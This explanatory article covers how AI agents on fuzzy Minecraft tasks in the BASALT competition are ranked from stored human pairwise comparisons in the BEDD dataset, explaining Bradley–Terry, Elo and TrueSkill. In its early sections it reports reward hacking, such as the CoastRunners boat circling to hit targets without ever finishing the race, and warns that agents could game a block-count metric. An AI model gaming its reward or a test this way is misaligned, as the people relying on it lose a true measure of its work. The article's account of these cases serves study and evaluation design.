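# Ranking new AI agents with shared human pairwise comparisons

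## Why some tasks are judged by comparing two agents

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment such as a video game, a computer desktop or the surroundings of a robot. For many tasks, a formula can measure how well an agent did, such as by counting the points it scored in a game or the distance a simulated robot walked. Other tasks have no such formula. Most people can tell whether a house suits its village, but nobody has a short program that measures this. For these hard-to-specify tasks, which researchers also call "fuzzy tasks", a person called the judge watches recordings of two agents attempting the same task and picks the one that did better. Each such choice is called a pairwise comparison.

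Judges cost money, and each new agent needs judging too. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep and share old comparisons, so that others can rank a new agent among the old ones without paying to repeat those comparisons. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides such a collection, with more than 3,000 comparisons of agents and people playing Minecraft.

### How a written reward goes wrong

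The usual way to train an agent is reinforcement learning. At each step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ, and the environment returns a number *r*ₜ, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to maximize the total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The same total is often used to compare two agents, and the one with the higher total is judged better.

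Someone has to write the reward function, the program that computes *r*ₜ. Sometimes this is easy. In one Minecraft task that Milani and colleagues include for quick experiments, the agent has to obtain a diamond shovel, and it earns reward each time it gets the next item in the chain of materials leading to the shovel. The program only has to check whether the item is in the agent's inventory.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a game whose score was a poor measure of its aim. Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing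 games. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly here. Points for targets are what DeepMind (2020) calls a shaping reward, which is given on the way to the goal to make learning easier. Unless the designer gives shaping rewards a particular mathematical form, they can change which policy is best. In CoastRunners, the best policy under the score as written was to go in circles. The benchmark could not have revealed the error, because it graded the agent with the same score used to train it. On a leaderboard sorted by score, the circling boat would have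 ranked above the human racers, so someone had to watch it to notice the problem.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, blame the use of the reward function in training as the definition of correct behaviour in every situation, including those the designer never thought about. They would rather treat it as possibly flawed evidence of what the designer wants, and add demonstrations, corrections and comparisons from people as further evidence. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat out of its lagoon. This seems right, because hardly anyone who saw both would choose the lagoon over a completed race.

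### Four tasks without a reward function

Researchers studying such feedback need tasks on which it matters, but the standard test environments turned out to be poor for this because their design already indicates the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that does anything other than play as intended gets stuck or dies, so even agents driven purely by curiosity, which never receive the score, tend to score well. Shah and colleagues also cite an experiment with Hopper, a simulated robot, in which a constant reward for every step was enough to reach about a third of expert performance, since staying upright goes along with scoring.

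Minecraft does this far less. Players pursue many different aims in its open world of blocks, which they can dig up, carry and stack. The organisers of BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, chose it for competitions in 2021 and 2022 and set four tasks, each defined by a few sentences of English, without a reward function. The table is based on the task pages of MineRL, the software package agents use to play the game. The game advances 20 steps per second.

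| Task | What the agent must do | What it starts with | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Explore from a plain, find a cave and stop inside it; digging down from the surface is forbidden | Nothing | 3,600 steps (3 minutes) |
| MakeWaterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall in the hills, then take a scenic "picture" of it | A water bucket, 20 cobblestones, two tools | 6,000 steps (5 minutes) |
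| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, harming neither villagers nor buildings | Fences, gates and food to lure animals | 6,000 steps (5 minutes) |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's style, in a fitting place, without damaging the village, then turn slowly to show it | 30 kinds of item, mostly building materials | 14,400 steps (12 minutes) |

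Minecraft has no camera, so the picture of the waterfall is simply whatever the agent is looking at when it ends the attempt.

The village house task best shows why a scoring program is so hard to write. Villages in deserts, savannahs and spruce forests use different materials, which a public wiki lists, so a program could judge style by counting blocks of the right material. But in a spruce forest, a heap of spruce logs would then get full marks. If the program also required resemblance to the existing houses, the best strategy would be to copy a neighbouring house block for block. The organisers told the people who recorded demonstrations that an exact copy was unnecessary and that slight deviations within the same style were of more interest. The program would therefore have to reward likeness only up to some point, and nobody can say where that point is.

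A program with access to the game's internal state could list the village blocks that have gone missing, but this would be an imperfect measure of damage, because the instructions let the builder reshape the ground to make room and count taking animals from a pen as harm. The house must also be in an "appropriate location", for which the task page gives one example, next to the path through the village. Even if a program could measure all of this, the programmer would still have to decide how to weigh trampled crops against a handsome roof.

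Cruder measurements can also be useful. Milani and colleagues estimated how many blocks people placed when building houses by counting right mouse clicks, and found around 180 per attempt. An agent that places no blocks has surely built nothing, so the count is worth watching during training. They warn against training an agent to raise it, because agents can exploit it easily. An agent might, for example, keep placing blocks without building a house.

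A scoring program for these tasks may still be possible. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Shah, Wang and colleagues describe choosing tasks that rest on high-level concepts a program cannot easily identify. They wanted to recreate a situation common outside games, where the reward function is too hard to write down. A judge therefore reads the task description, watches two agents attempt the task from the same starting point in the same generated world, and decides which completed it better.

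### Why judges compare instead of giving marks

A judge could also watch one video and score it out of ten. This would be simpler to organise, and a score seems to carry more information than a comparison. If a judge gives one attempt a seven and another a four, we can tell which was better, but we couldn't work out those scores from knowing only that the first attempt won.

People are not good at giving consistent scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from human judgements of short video clips. They chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The difference was most marked for simulated robots and for behaviours with no ready-made score, such as a backflip. Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno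 and Mateega (2025) asked professional designers and developers to judge websites made by AI tools. They rejected absolute ratings as noisy because designers interpret the scale differently and their scores shift with what they have in mind when they start.

Half-finished work makes this worse, and current agents have produced a great deal of it on the BASALT tasks. Milani and colleagues ask how to score an agent that completes only part of a task, and how to keep that score consistent with other agents' scores. An agent might build three straight walls in the right wood and then run out of time. One judge could reasonably give it a two because there is no house, and another a six because the walls are well built. If the two judges instead compared it with an agent that spent twelve minutes digging up the village farm, they would very likely agree on which did better. Inconsistent scores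 are a bigger problem if the judgements are to be stored, because a six from one year's judges would have to mean the same as a six from the next year's.

Comparisons give more accurate estimates than numeric scores only when people make sufficiently less error in comparing than in scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) explains that if people compared two items by scoring both and reporting only which score was higher, the comparisons could never give better estimates than the scores themselves. In the paper's experiments, which covered a variety of tasks, a single score was often significantly noisier on average than a single comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyzes equal numbers of scores and comparisons, with a different noise level for each kind, and shows that the better choice depends on how far apart the two levels are.

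Recent evidence suggests that comparison also modestly helps automated judges, which are programs that judge in place of a person. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), language models judged 4,897 records that people had already rated, either by giving each record a mark from 1 to 7 or by comparing records in pairs. Rankings built from five models' comparisons agreed with the human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than rankings from direct marks did. Part of that improvement comes from pooling five judges. For a single model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, there was essentially no gain on one of the measures (76.53 percent agreement against 76.49).

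Comparisons also have a limitation that reducing noise cannot remove. They show which attempt was better, but not whether either was any good. In the 2021 competition, the ten teams and the organisers' own baseline agent all scored between −0.12 and 0.18 on the village house, on a scale where the best waterfall agent reached 2.81. Eleven agents could have received those scores whether they all built well or all built badly, so readers have to rely on the organisers' account to learn that little progress had been made. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Their comparisons included no website by a human designer, so their results rank the AI tools against one another but cannot show whether the winner reaches a professional standard. Including people among the competitors helps a good deal, and the 2022 BASALT comparisons included two human experts, who finished far above every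 program.

Pass/fail questions can add information that comparisons miss. In 2022 the judges of the waterfall task first said, for each player separately, whether it had created a waterfall and whether it ended the video looking at one. Only then did they compare the two players on criteria such as the choice of location and the quality of the picture, and finally overall. The results for GoUp, the best program that year, show why the form needs both kinds of question. Milani and colleagues report that GoUp created waterfalls at close to the human rate but did much worse on everything else, including the location and the photograph. It would have looked almost as good as people on a pass/fail test alone, while judges who only made comparisons would not have recorded how often it succeeded in creating a waterfall.

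### From comparisons to a latent score

A pile of comparisons is not yet a ranking. Agent A may have beaten B in seven matches out of ten while C beat B in six, and A and C may never have met. The standard way to bring such results together is to suppose that each agent has a latent score, a number that nobody observes directly and that shows itself only through wins and losses. Write *s*A for the score of agent A and *s*B for that of agent B. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the chance that a judge prefers A:

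P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*A − *s*B)))

If the two scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and A's chance of winning the comparison is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 73 percent. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. The chance approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, which suits human judges, who disagree most about close pairs and occasionally get an obvious one wrong.

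The formula uses only the difference between two agents' latent scores, so adding 100 to every agent's score changes no prediction. Like the comparisons it is estimated from, a high score shows only that an agent is better than the others in the set, and they may all be poor. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

The model also assumes that one number is enough to describe each agent. If A is ahead of B by 1 and B is ahead of C by 1, then A must be ahead of C by 2 and should win 88 percent of their matches, even if no judge has ever compared the two. This makes stored comparisons useful for ranking newcomers, because a few matches against known agents also help predict a newcomer's results against the others. The assumption fails if judges prefer A's tidy house to B's large one, B's large one to C's well-placed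 one, and C's well-placed one to A's tidy one. No three numbers can reproduce these preferences, and the model will give the three agents about equal scores. The BASALT organisers computed scores with a related method, TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each score is.

The same formula is also used to train reward models. Ranking 17 agents means estimating 17 scores, one for each agent, and an eighteenth agent has no score until someone compares it with at least one of the others. A reward model is instead a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a piece of behaviour and returns a number. Christiano and colleagues had their network predict a reward for each observation and action in a clip of one or two seconds, added up the rewards over the clip, and used the sums for two clips as *s*A and *s*B in the formula. Training then adjusts the network until its predicted preferences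 match those of the judges.

A function of this kind can score behaviour that no judge has seen, including every attempt an agent makes during training, so it can replace the reward function that nobody managed to write. But its scores for unfamiliar behaviour are guesses, and an agent trained on them will seek out behaviour that the function scores too highly, much as the boat sought out its three targets.

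## What a shared pool of comparisons contains

Estimating latent scores requires only a list of verdicts, such as "A beat B". Training a reward model also requires the behaviour that the judge saw, and anyone who wants to add an agent later must be able to recreate the original judging. The usefulness of a shared pool therefore depends on what its makers kept alongside the verdicts. Milani and colleagues kept much of this material for the 2022 BASALT competition. Their dataset, BEDD, includes the answers that judges gave between November 2022 and January 2023, which were used to rank the competitors.

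### One comparison from start to finish

Both agents in a comparison start from the same seed, the number from which Minecraft generates a world, so neither gets a better village or hillside. The organisers kept certain seeds for evaluation, ran every submitted agent on them and recorded what happened. They had to choose the seeds for the animal pen task carefully, because they had promised villages with suitable animals nearby and the game can start a player in a snowy region with no animals.

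In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, their retrospective on the competition, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) describe using the competitors' ten seeds to record two expert players and a program that acts at random. BEDD lists eleven seeds for each task, so one world per task may have no human recording to compare with a new agent's.

The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. When a judge accepted a job, a website picked one of the four tasks at random and showed two recordings from the same seed side by side, under the task description. A rule based on the agents' current ratings chose the pair. The judge could also open example videos of good attempts, with notes on why they were good.

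The judge first answered direct questions, shown under the recordings, about what each player had achieved. The animal pen task had six of these, including whether the pen had a gate and whether it held at least two animals of the same type. The judge then answered comparative questions, such as which player chose the better location. Every task included the question of which player seemed more human-like. Finally, the judge gave an overall verdict of left, right or draw and had to justify it in at least 100 characters.

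The instructions presented the detailed questions as help in reaching the verdict. The questions probably made judges look more closely, but they may also have influenced the verdict. Someone who has just answered seven questions about a house's site, blocks and style is likely to weigh those things more heavily than someone who only watched the videos. A researcher who uses a shorter form when adding a new agent might get slightly different verdicts for that reason alone.

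BEDD stores all the answers in a single file. Each record has these fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Agents | The names of the two agents |
| Videos | The two recordings that the judge saw |
| Overall verdict | Left, Right or Draw |
| Justification | The judge's reasons, in free text |
| Direct answers | For each of one to six questions, which player achieved it: Left, Right or Both |
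| Comparative answers | For each of four to seven questions: Left, Right, Draw or N/A |

The justifications average 36 to 39 words, depending on the task, and total about 114,000 words. In one that Milani and colleagues picked at random, a judge preferred the player on the right for building a house, but added that he "failed to use the appropriate type of block". The overall verdict records only a win for the right-hand player, while the justification also shows that the winning house had a fault, which could matter to someone training a reward model to recognise good houses.

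Keeping the form also lets people outside the competition see a mistake in it. Participants were told on the competition page that pressing the Escape key took the picture and ended the waterfall task, but the judges' form described taking the picture by throwing a snowball, probably a leftover from an earlier version of the task. The mistake may have done little harm, since the direct question was only whether the player ended the video looking at a waterfall it had made.

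### Size and cost

The pool contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges. It covers 17 agents: the programs of the 13 best teams, a baseline program from the organisers, the random agent, and two human experts who helped create BEDD. The baseline learned to imitate recorded human play, a method called behavioural cloning.

| Task | Comparisons | Direct questions | Comparative questions | Judging hours | Average minutes per comparison |
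|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 1 | 7 | 60 | 5.0 |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 2 | 4 | 56 | 4.9 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 6 | 4 | 81 | 5.3 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 1 | 7 | 76 | 6.3 |
| Total | 3,049 | | | 273 | |

The organisers collected extra answers for the two village tasks, where judges declared more draws. Each comparison involves two agents, so the average agent appears in about 359 comparisons, or roughly 90 per task.

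Milani and colleagues also report 27,905 comparison points, which include the answers to the detailed questions. Multiplying each task's comparisons by its number of questions, counting the overall verdict as one, and adding the results gives exactly this total, so it seems to include every question that judges saw, even where the answer was "N/A" or neither player had achieved anything. The answers are also not independent, since a judge who prefers one house overall will probably prefer its location and looks too. For ranking agents, 3,049 is the better measure of how much evidence the pool holds.

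The organisers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid 3.75 dollars for it, or 15 dollars an hour. Milani and colleagues report that judges took 5.12 minutes on average, which raised the pay to almost 44 dollars an hour. (Dividing the 273 hours by the number of comparisons gives an average of 5.4 minutes.) The whole collection cost 14,849 dollars, or about 4.87 dollars per comparison, including bonuses for judges who helped to fix problems with the form.

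In the house task, an agent may spend up to 12 minutes building, so two full-length recordings would last 24 minutes, yet the average judge finished the whole form in just over six. Unless many agents stopped early or the recordings played faster than the game, judges must often have skipped through them. Skipping would hardly matter when only one agent builds a house. It would matter more for the question about harm to the village, because an agent can trample a farm in a few seconds.

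The cost also gives a rough idea of how much sharing can save. If a new agent needed 359 comparisons, the average for the agents already in the pool, they would cost about $1,750 at the same price, while collecting the entire pool again would cost nearly $15,000. Paying even $1,750 after every change to an agent would be expensive, so Milani and colleagues also hope that others will use BEDD to develop automated judges for early checks, with people still doing the final evaluation.

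### What the detailed questions reveal

A single verdict shows which agent did better but not why the other did worse. The detailed questions can help explain why. GoUp, the winning program of 2022, already made waterfalls at nearly the human rate, but a developer who saw only that it lost to people might have spent weeks on its handling of the water bucket.

The cave task gives a more precise diagnosis because its comparative questions separate the stages of a search: looking in unexplored areas, heading for places likely to have caves, noticing a cave that comes into view, and realising that the task is complete. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at reaching promising areas but struggled to find caves. They suggest that its cave detector may be the weak part. This is plausible because, according to their retrospective, GoUp used one neural network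 to move around and another to recognise caves, which the team had trained on 10,000 labelled images. The team could have improved the second network without changing the first.

These findings come from a detailed analysis of only part of the pool, the 394 comparisons among six agents (GoUp, the runner-up UniTeam, the baseline, the random agent and the two human experts). Each agent appears in an average of about 33 comparisons per task. That is probably enough to show a large gap between GoUp and the human experts, but small differences between programs could easily be due to chance.

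The answers are purely relative, so they also cannot show how bad GoUp's locations and pictures were. GoUp would lose every question about location whether its choices were always terrible or just slightly worse than the human experts' each time.

The random agent serves as a check on the judges. It presses keys at random, so it should do badly on almost every question. The one exception is harm to the village, where it may do well because it achieves so little, so a low harm score alone is not evidence of careful building. If judges often said that the random agent built the better-looking house, their answers would be mostly noise. Milani and colleagues recommend looking at its results first whenever someone collects new answers.

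Simple text analysis of the justifications was much less useful. Milani and colleagues used software to label the tone of each one as positive, neutral or negative. About 92 percent were positive when the comparison included a human expert, 74 percent when it included GoUp, 66 percent for UniTeam and 63 percent for the random agent. After correction for the number of tests, the differences between programs were not statistically significant. Tone therefore separated people from programs, but it could not reliably separate UniTeam, the second-best team, from an agent pressing random keys, although judges' verdicts ranked UniTeam well above that agent. Analysing what judges wrote about walls, animals or caves might work better.

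### What others need to reuse the pool

Suppose a research group has trained a new agent and wants to compare it with the 17 in BEDD. The group runs the agent on the published seeds, records its attempts, and asks people to judge them side by side with the stored recordings. This is possible only because Milani and colleagues released the old recordings as well as the judgments on them. Without the recordings, the group would have to get each old program running again, and could never recreate the two human players' exact attempts.

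Milani and colleagues also released the judging software. It runs the web page with the form, stores the answers in a database and lets researchers add or remove agents. Other code calculates ratings from the answers and draws the figures. The release also includes the entry test for judges, a short Minecraft quiz with questions such as what a bed is for and which creatures can hurt a player. Groups can load the quiz directly into Mechanical Turk. Judges who had never played the game might not recognise a cave entrance or know which blocks belong in a desert village, and their verdicts would be hard to combine with the old ones.

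The new agent must also have faced the same problem as the old ones. Milani and colleagues mention an earlier Minecraft benchmark in which the agent had to obtain a diamond. The many researchers who claimed to have solved it had often given their agents the full state of the game, simplified the game's workings or reduced the available actions by hand. To prevent this, the BASALT rules let the agent see only the image on the screen and forbid changes to the environment. Researchers may restrict the agent's actions, but must do so for all the methods they compare.

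The software version also matters. According to the developers' description reproduced in the Ecosyste.ms entry *The MineRL Python Package*, the 2022 competition needs version 1.0 of the package, while the 2021 competition ran on version 0.4. Between these versions, the developers moved to a newer edition of Minecraft, enlarged the default image from 64 by 64 pixels to 640 by 360, and replaced ready-made crafting commands with mouse control. The same seed can also generate a different world in another edition of the game. Judgments of 2021 agents therefore cannot simply be added to the 2022 pool, even though the four tasks kept their names.

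During the competition, the organisers enforced their rules by inspecting the finalists' code and retraining their agents on fixed hardware, for up to four days and with at most ten hours of human feedback. Nobody does this for a group that downloads the pool. In *BASALT*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of the organisers accepts that the benchmark relies on researchers to follow the rules, and points out that science already relies on them to report results honestly. This is reasonable, but the seeds for the eleven test worlds are published, and even an honest developer who keeps checking an agent in those worlds will gradually tune it to them, perhaps without meaning to. A careful group would develop the agent on other seeds and run it on the published ones only at the end.

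BEDD also contains material for training the new agent. Its 13,928 demonstration videos, 361 hours in total, show people doing the four tasks and include every key press and mouse movement. Most come from 20 paid contractors. Milani and colleagues count 95 percent of the attempts as successes, but this means only that the player ended the attempt instead of dying or running out of time. One player pressed the key to finish within two seconds, probably by accident. In 67 other attempts, a player found a cave and then kept exploring, which would teach an imitating agent not to stop. Milani and colleagues list such cases so that users can remove them, and estimate that they make up less than one percent of the data. The videos have no comparisons attached, so they cannot be used by themselves to rank anyone.

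### Limits and upkeep

Milani and colleagues did not collect demographic information about the judges. This makes the judges harder to identify, but nobody can check whether, for example, younger players prefer different houses. The task descriptions are all in English, and Milani and colleagues suggest that other languages might reveal cultural differences in how people judge. They acknowledge that "human-like" is vague. A judge could picture an expert, who moves quickly and wastes nothing, or a beginner, who gets lost and falls in the water, and would judge the same video differently depending on which they pictured.

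The creators do not plan to add more data. A fixed set of opponents keeps results comparable from year to year, but once new programs easily beat all 13 teams, only the comparisons with the two human experts will be of much use in measuring how good they are. With a fixed set of tasks, researchers may also overfit, getting better at these four tasks without getting better at learning from people in general. Milani and colleagues warn that releasing all the data and code could encourage this and give a false signal of progress. They propose adding more tasks without a scoring program, in Minecraft and elsewhere.

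When BEDD's creators released it, they promised to maintain it as needed and to accept code improvements from users. The paper has not changed since its first version in December 2023, and Milani and colleagues gave the same counts and link when they presented the dataset again at a 2024 workshop. One would expect this of a finished dataset, and the file of comparisons needs little maintenance. It is stored on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, with a permanent identifier and a licence that allows almost any use.

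The software for running a new agent is more likely to cause trouble. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists January 2025 as the date of the last change to the MineRL package, with 234 issues still open. For *Video-Pre-Training*, OpenAI's code for the Minecraft network on which BEDD's example agent is built, it lists June 2024. The index last checked the two projects in March and April 2025. SourcePulse's *minerl by minerllabs* labels the package's developers inactive and counts no new issues or proposed changes in 30 days. It puts the last change six months back, so this check probably dates from mid-2025. These records don't show whether anyone maintains the software in 2026, so a group planning to use it should first check that it can still run the game.

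Downloads can disappear too. The original servers for an older MineRL dataset had stopped working by June 2024, and the maintainers had to upload copies to Zenodo. BEDD's 651 gigabytes of demonstration videos were released on an OpenAI server and have no permanent identifier, so they are more at risk of being lost this way than the comparisons.

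## Turning comparisons into scores

The Bradley–Terry model, Elo and TrueSkill all estimate latent scores from the judges' verdicts. The main practical difference is that Bradley–Terry fits all the verdicts together, while Elo and TrueSkill process them one at a time.

### Bradley–Terry: all the results at once

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the latent scores that would have made the observed results most probable. Write *w*ᵢⱼ for the number of times agent *i* beat agent *j*. The likelihood, the probability of the whole set of results, is the product of the model's probabilities for every comparison in it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum over all pairs, which is easier to maximize:

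log-likelihood = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × log P(*i* beats *j*)

Suppose again that A beat B in seven matches out of ten, C beat B in six out of ten, and A and C never met. The best fit puts A above B by ln(7/3), or 0.85, and C above B by ln(6/4), or 0.41. A is therefore 0.44 above C, which gives it a 61 percent chance of beating C.

With more agents, the results rarely fit together so neatly, and a computer has to approach the answer in steps. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual procedure to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced the model in 1929, before Bradley and Terry. Zermelo worked with strengths *g* = exp(*s*), so that A beats B with probability *g*A/(*g*A + *g*B). Each step multiplies an agent's strength by the ratio of its actual wins to the wins predicted from the current strengths. If all three agents start at 1, the prediction for A is five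 wins in its ten matches. It won seven, so its strength becomes 1.4. B won seven of its 20 matches against a prediction of ten, so its strength drops to 0.7. Further steps bring the ratio between them to 7 to 3. A variant that Mark Newman published in 2023 usually needs far fewer steps.

The model uses only differences between scores, so the comparison results don't determine the scores' overall level. Users set it by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero or by fixing one agent's score at zero.

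All the agents' scores are comparable only if a chain of comparisons links every agent to every other. Suppose a pool has two groups of agents and no matches between the groups. Raising every score in one group by five would not change the model's predictions for any match that took place, so the data could not show which group is better. A single match between the groups would link their scores, but the estimated gap between the groups would be very uncertain.

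Even a linked pool can fail to give finite scores. If an agent has won all its matches, a higher score always fits the results better, so its estimated score grows without limit. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores exist only if, for every division of the agents into two groups, each group contains an agent that beat someone in the other. This condition fails if, for example, two human experts beat each other but never lose to a program. The usual remedy is a mild penalty on extreme scores, which has the same effect as assuming in advance that very large differences are unlikely.

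### Elo: one result at a time

Arpad Elo developed his system for chess in 1959, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. It stores one rating *R* per player and changes it after each game:

new *R*A = *R*A + *K* × (*y* − *p*), where *p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

Here *y* is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and *p* is A's chance of winning, calculated from the old ratings. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant *K*, often 32, limits how far one game can move a rating. The formula for *p* is the Bradley–Terry rule in different units, where a latent score difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Each update is a small step towards scores that make the latest result more probable.

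Elo never revisits earlier results, so their order matters. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and A wins. With *K* = 32, A moves to 1516 and B to 1484. If B wins the rematch, it gains slightly more than 16 points because it was rated lower, and it finishes at about 1501.5 to A's 1498.5. If B had won first and A second, A would have finished about three points ahead instead. Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores in either order.

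Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players because their skill changes. A stored program's skill doesn't change, so the order in which judges answered should not affect its rank. When the whole pool of comparisons is available, fitting Bradley–Terry scores to it avoids this problem. Elo also doesn't track how uncertain each rating is, so chess organisations treat a player's rating as provisional for roughly the first 20 games.

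### TrueSkill: a mean and an uncertainty

Microsoft used TrueSkill to match players on its Xbox Live service. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes each player's skill with a bell curve. The mean μ is the current estimate of the skill, and the standard deviation σ is the uncertainty in that estimate. A player's performance in a single match varies around their skill with a fixed standard deviation β, and the player who performs better wins. On Xbox Live, new players started with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33, and β was half the starting σ.

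The table shows one update, in which new agent A beats new agent B and draws are impossible. Here, φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*, and Φ(*t*) is the area under the curve to the left of *t*.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total spread *c* | √(2β² + σA² + σB²) | 13.18 |
| Expected lead *t* | (μA − μB) / *c* | 0 |
| Surprise *v* | φ(*t*) / Φ(*t*) | 0.798 |
| Shrinkage *w* | *v* × (*v* + *t*) | 0.637 |
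| Winner's new mean | μA + *v* × σA² / *c* | 29.2 |
| Loser's new mean | μB − *v* × σB² / *c* | 20.8 |
| New uncertainty of each | σ × √(1 − *w* × σ² / *c*²) | 7.2 |

A less expected result makes *v* larger and moves the means further. Each agent's movement also scales with its own σ², so a result shifts a newcomer's mean a lot but has very little effect on an opponent whose skill is already well estimated. In Elo, both ratings would move by the same number of points.

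TrueSkill's scores also depend on the order of matches. If B wins the rematch, the formulas put B at about 26.5 and A at about 23.5, although each has won once. A full calculation using both results together would give them equal scores. The gap arises because TrueSkill reduces its estimates to a separate bell curve for each agent after every match, which loses information. The gap is smaller than the remaining uncertainty of about 6 on each score, and it should matter less as results accumulate. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) instead estimates chess players' skills in all years together, so that later games also revise earlier estimates.

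Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill and Elo on one-against-one games of Halo 2 and found that TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner nearly as often as Elo, in 32.4 percent of games compared with 33.2 percent. They then tested each system on the 20 percent of games that the other had predicted would be closest. Elo was wrong in 40.6 percent of its set and TrueSkill in 30.8 percent of its set.

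Xbox Live ranked players by μ − 3σ, so that nobody could reach the top through a few lucky wins. The winner in the table would score only 7.6 by this rule. The BASALT organisers ranked agents by the mean, μ, alone. This seems reasonable when each agent has appeared in about 90 comparisons per task, as theirs had, but would be risky for an agent with only five.

### Draws

In 2022, judges declared a draw in 28 percent of the cave comparisons, 31 percent of the waterfall comparisons and 44 percent in each of the two village tasks. In 2021 the rate was 80 percent. Milani and colleagues welcome the drop as a sign of more informative answers, but note that it may simply reflect the change from hired contractors to Mechanical Turk. With so many draws, how they are handled can affect the ranking considerably.

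Elo counts a draw as half a win, setting *y* to 0.5. A draw between agents with equal ratings changes neither rating, but a higher-rated agent loses points if it draws with a lower-rated one. The basic Bradley–Terry model does not include draws, so users can count each draw as half a win for both sides or choose an extended version. In the version by Rao and Kupper (1967), an agent wins only if its advantage in the match exceeds a threshold. Davidson (1970) instead treats a draw as a third outcome with weight ν√(*g*A*g*B), where the fitted number ν reflects how readily judges call a draw. With ν = 1, two equal agents draw a third of the time.

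TrueSkill uses a threshold, the draw margin ε. A match is a draw if the two performances differ by no more than ε. Herbrich and colleagues choose the margin from how often draws occur, using the formula

P(draw) = 2Φ(ε / (√2 × β)) − 1

For a draw rate of 44 percent, this gives a margin of about 3.5 on the Xbox scale. After a win, the update replaces *t* with *t* − ε/*c* in the formulas for *v* and *w*. Because a win now requires a lead larger than the margin, it moves the means slightly further. After a draw, the update uses a different pair of formulas, which pulls the means together.

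A draw between two new agents leaves both means at 25 but, with this margin, reduces each uncertainty to about 6.5, compared with about 7.1 after a win. The draw reduces it more because, in the model, a draw shows that two performances were close, while a win shows only which was better. This reasoning is less convincing when a judge has watched two agents wander around a village without building a pen. The judge may click "draw" because neither did anything worth preferring, and Milani and colleagues call such answers uninformative. The TrueSkill formulas still treat every draw as good evidence that two agents are equally skilled.

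### From four tasks to one ranking

An agent may be good at finding caves and hopeless at building houses, so the organisers computed separate TrueSkill scores for each task. To name a winner, they had to combine them. Simply averaging the scores would let the task with the widest spread decide the competition. They therefore converted each score *x* to

(*x* − μ) / max(σ, 1)

and averaged the four results. Here μ and σ no longer describe one agent's skill curve. They are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' scores on the task.

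Without the floor of 1, a task on which all agents did about equally well would have a tiny σ, and dividing by it would magnify meaningless differences. This could easily have happened in 2021, when the published house scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.09, while Shah and colleagues report that TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single agent was typically around 0.7. Dividing by 0.09 would have made random differences eleven times larger.

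The floor even decided who won in 2021. KAIROS came first with an average of 0.67, ahead of obsidian with 0.61 and NotYourRL with 0.55. Judging by the published scores, the spread was below 1 on every task except the waterfall. Dividing each task's scores by their own spread instead would put obsidian clearly first with about 1.3 and KAIROS fourth, behind a team called mina whose official average was 0.05.

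The organisers' choice is still the better one, because the differences on the house task were far too small to trust. But KAIROS won only because of its waterfall score of 2.81, and its other three scores add up to slightly less than zero. Shah and colleagues accept that rerunning the evaluation might have changed the order of the top three.

### The 2022 leaderboard

The table shows the top three teams of 2022 beside the human experts, the baseline and the random agent.

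| Competitor | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
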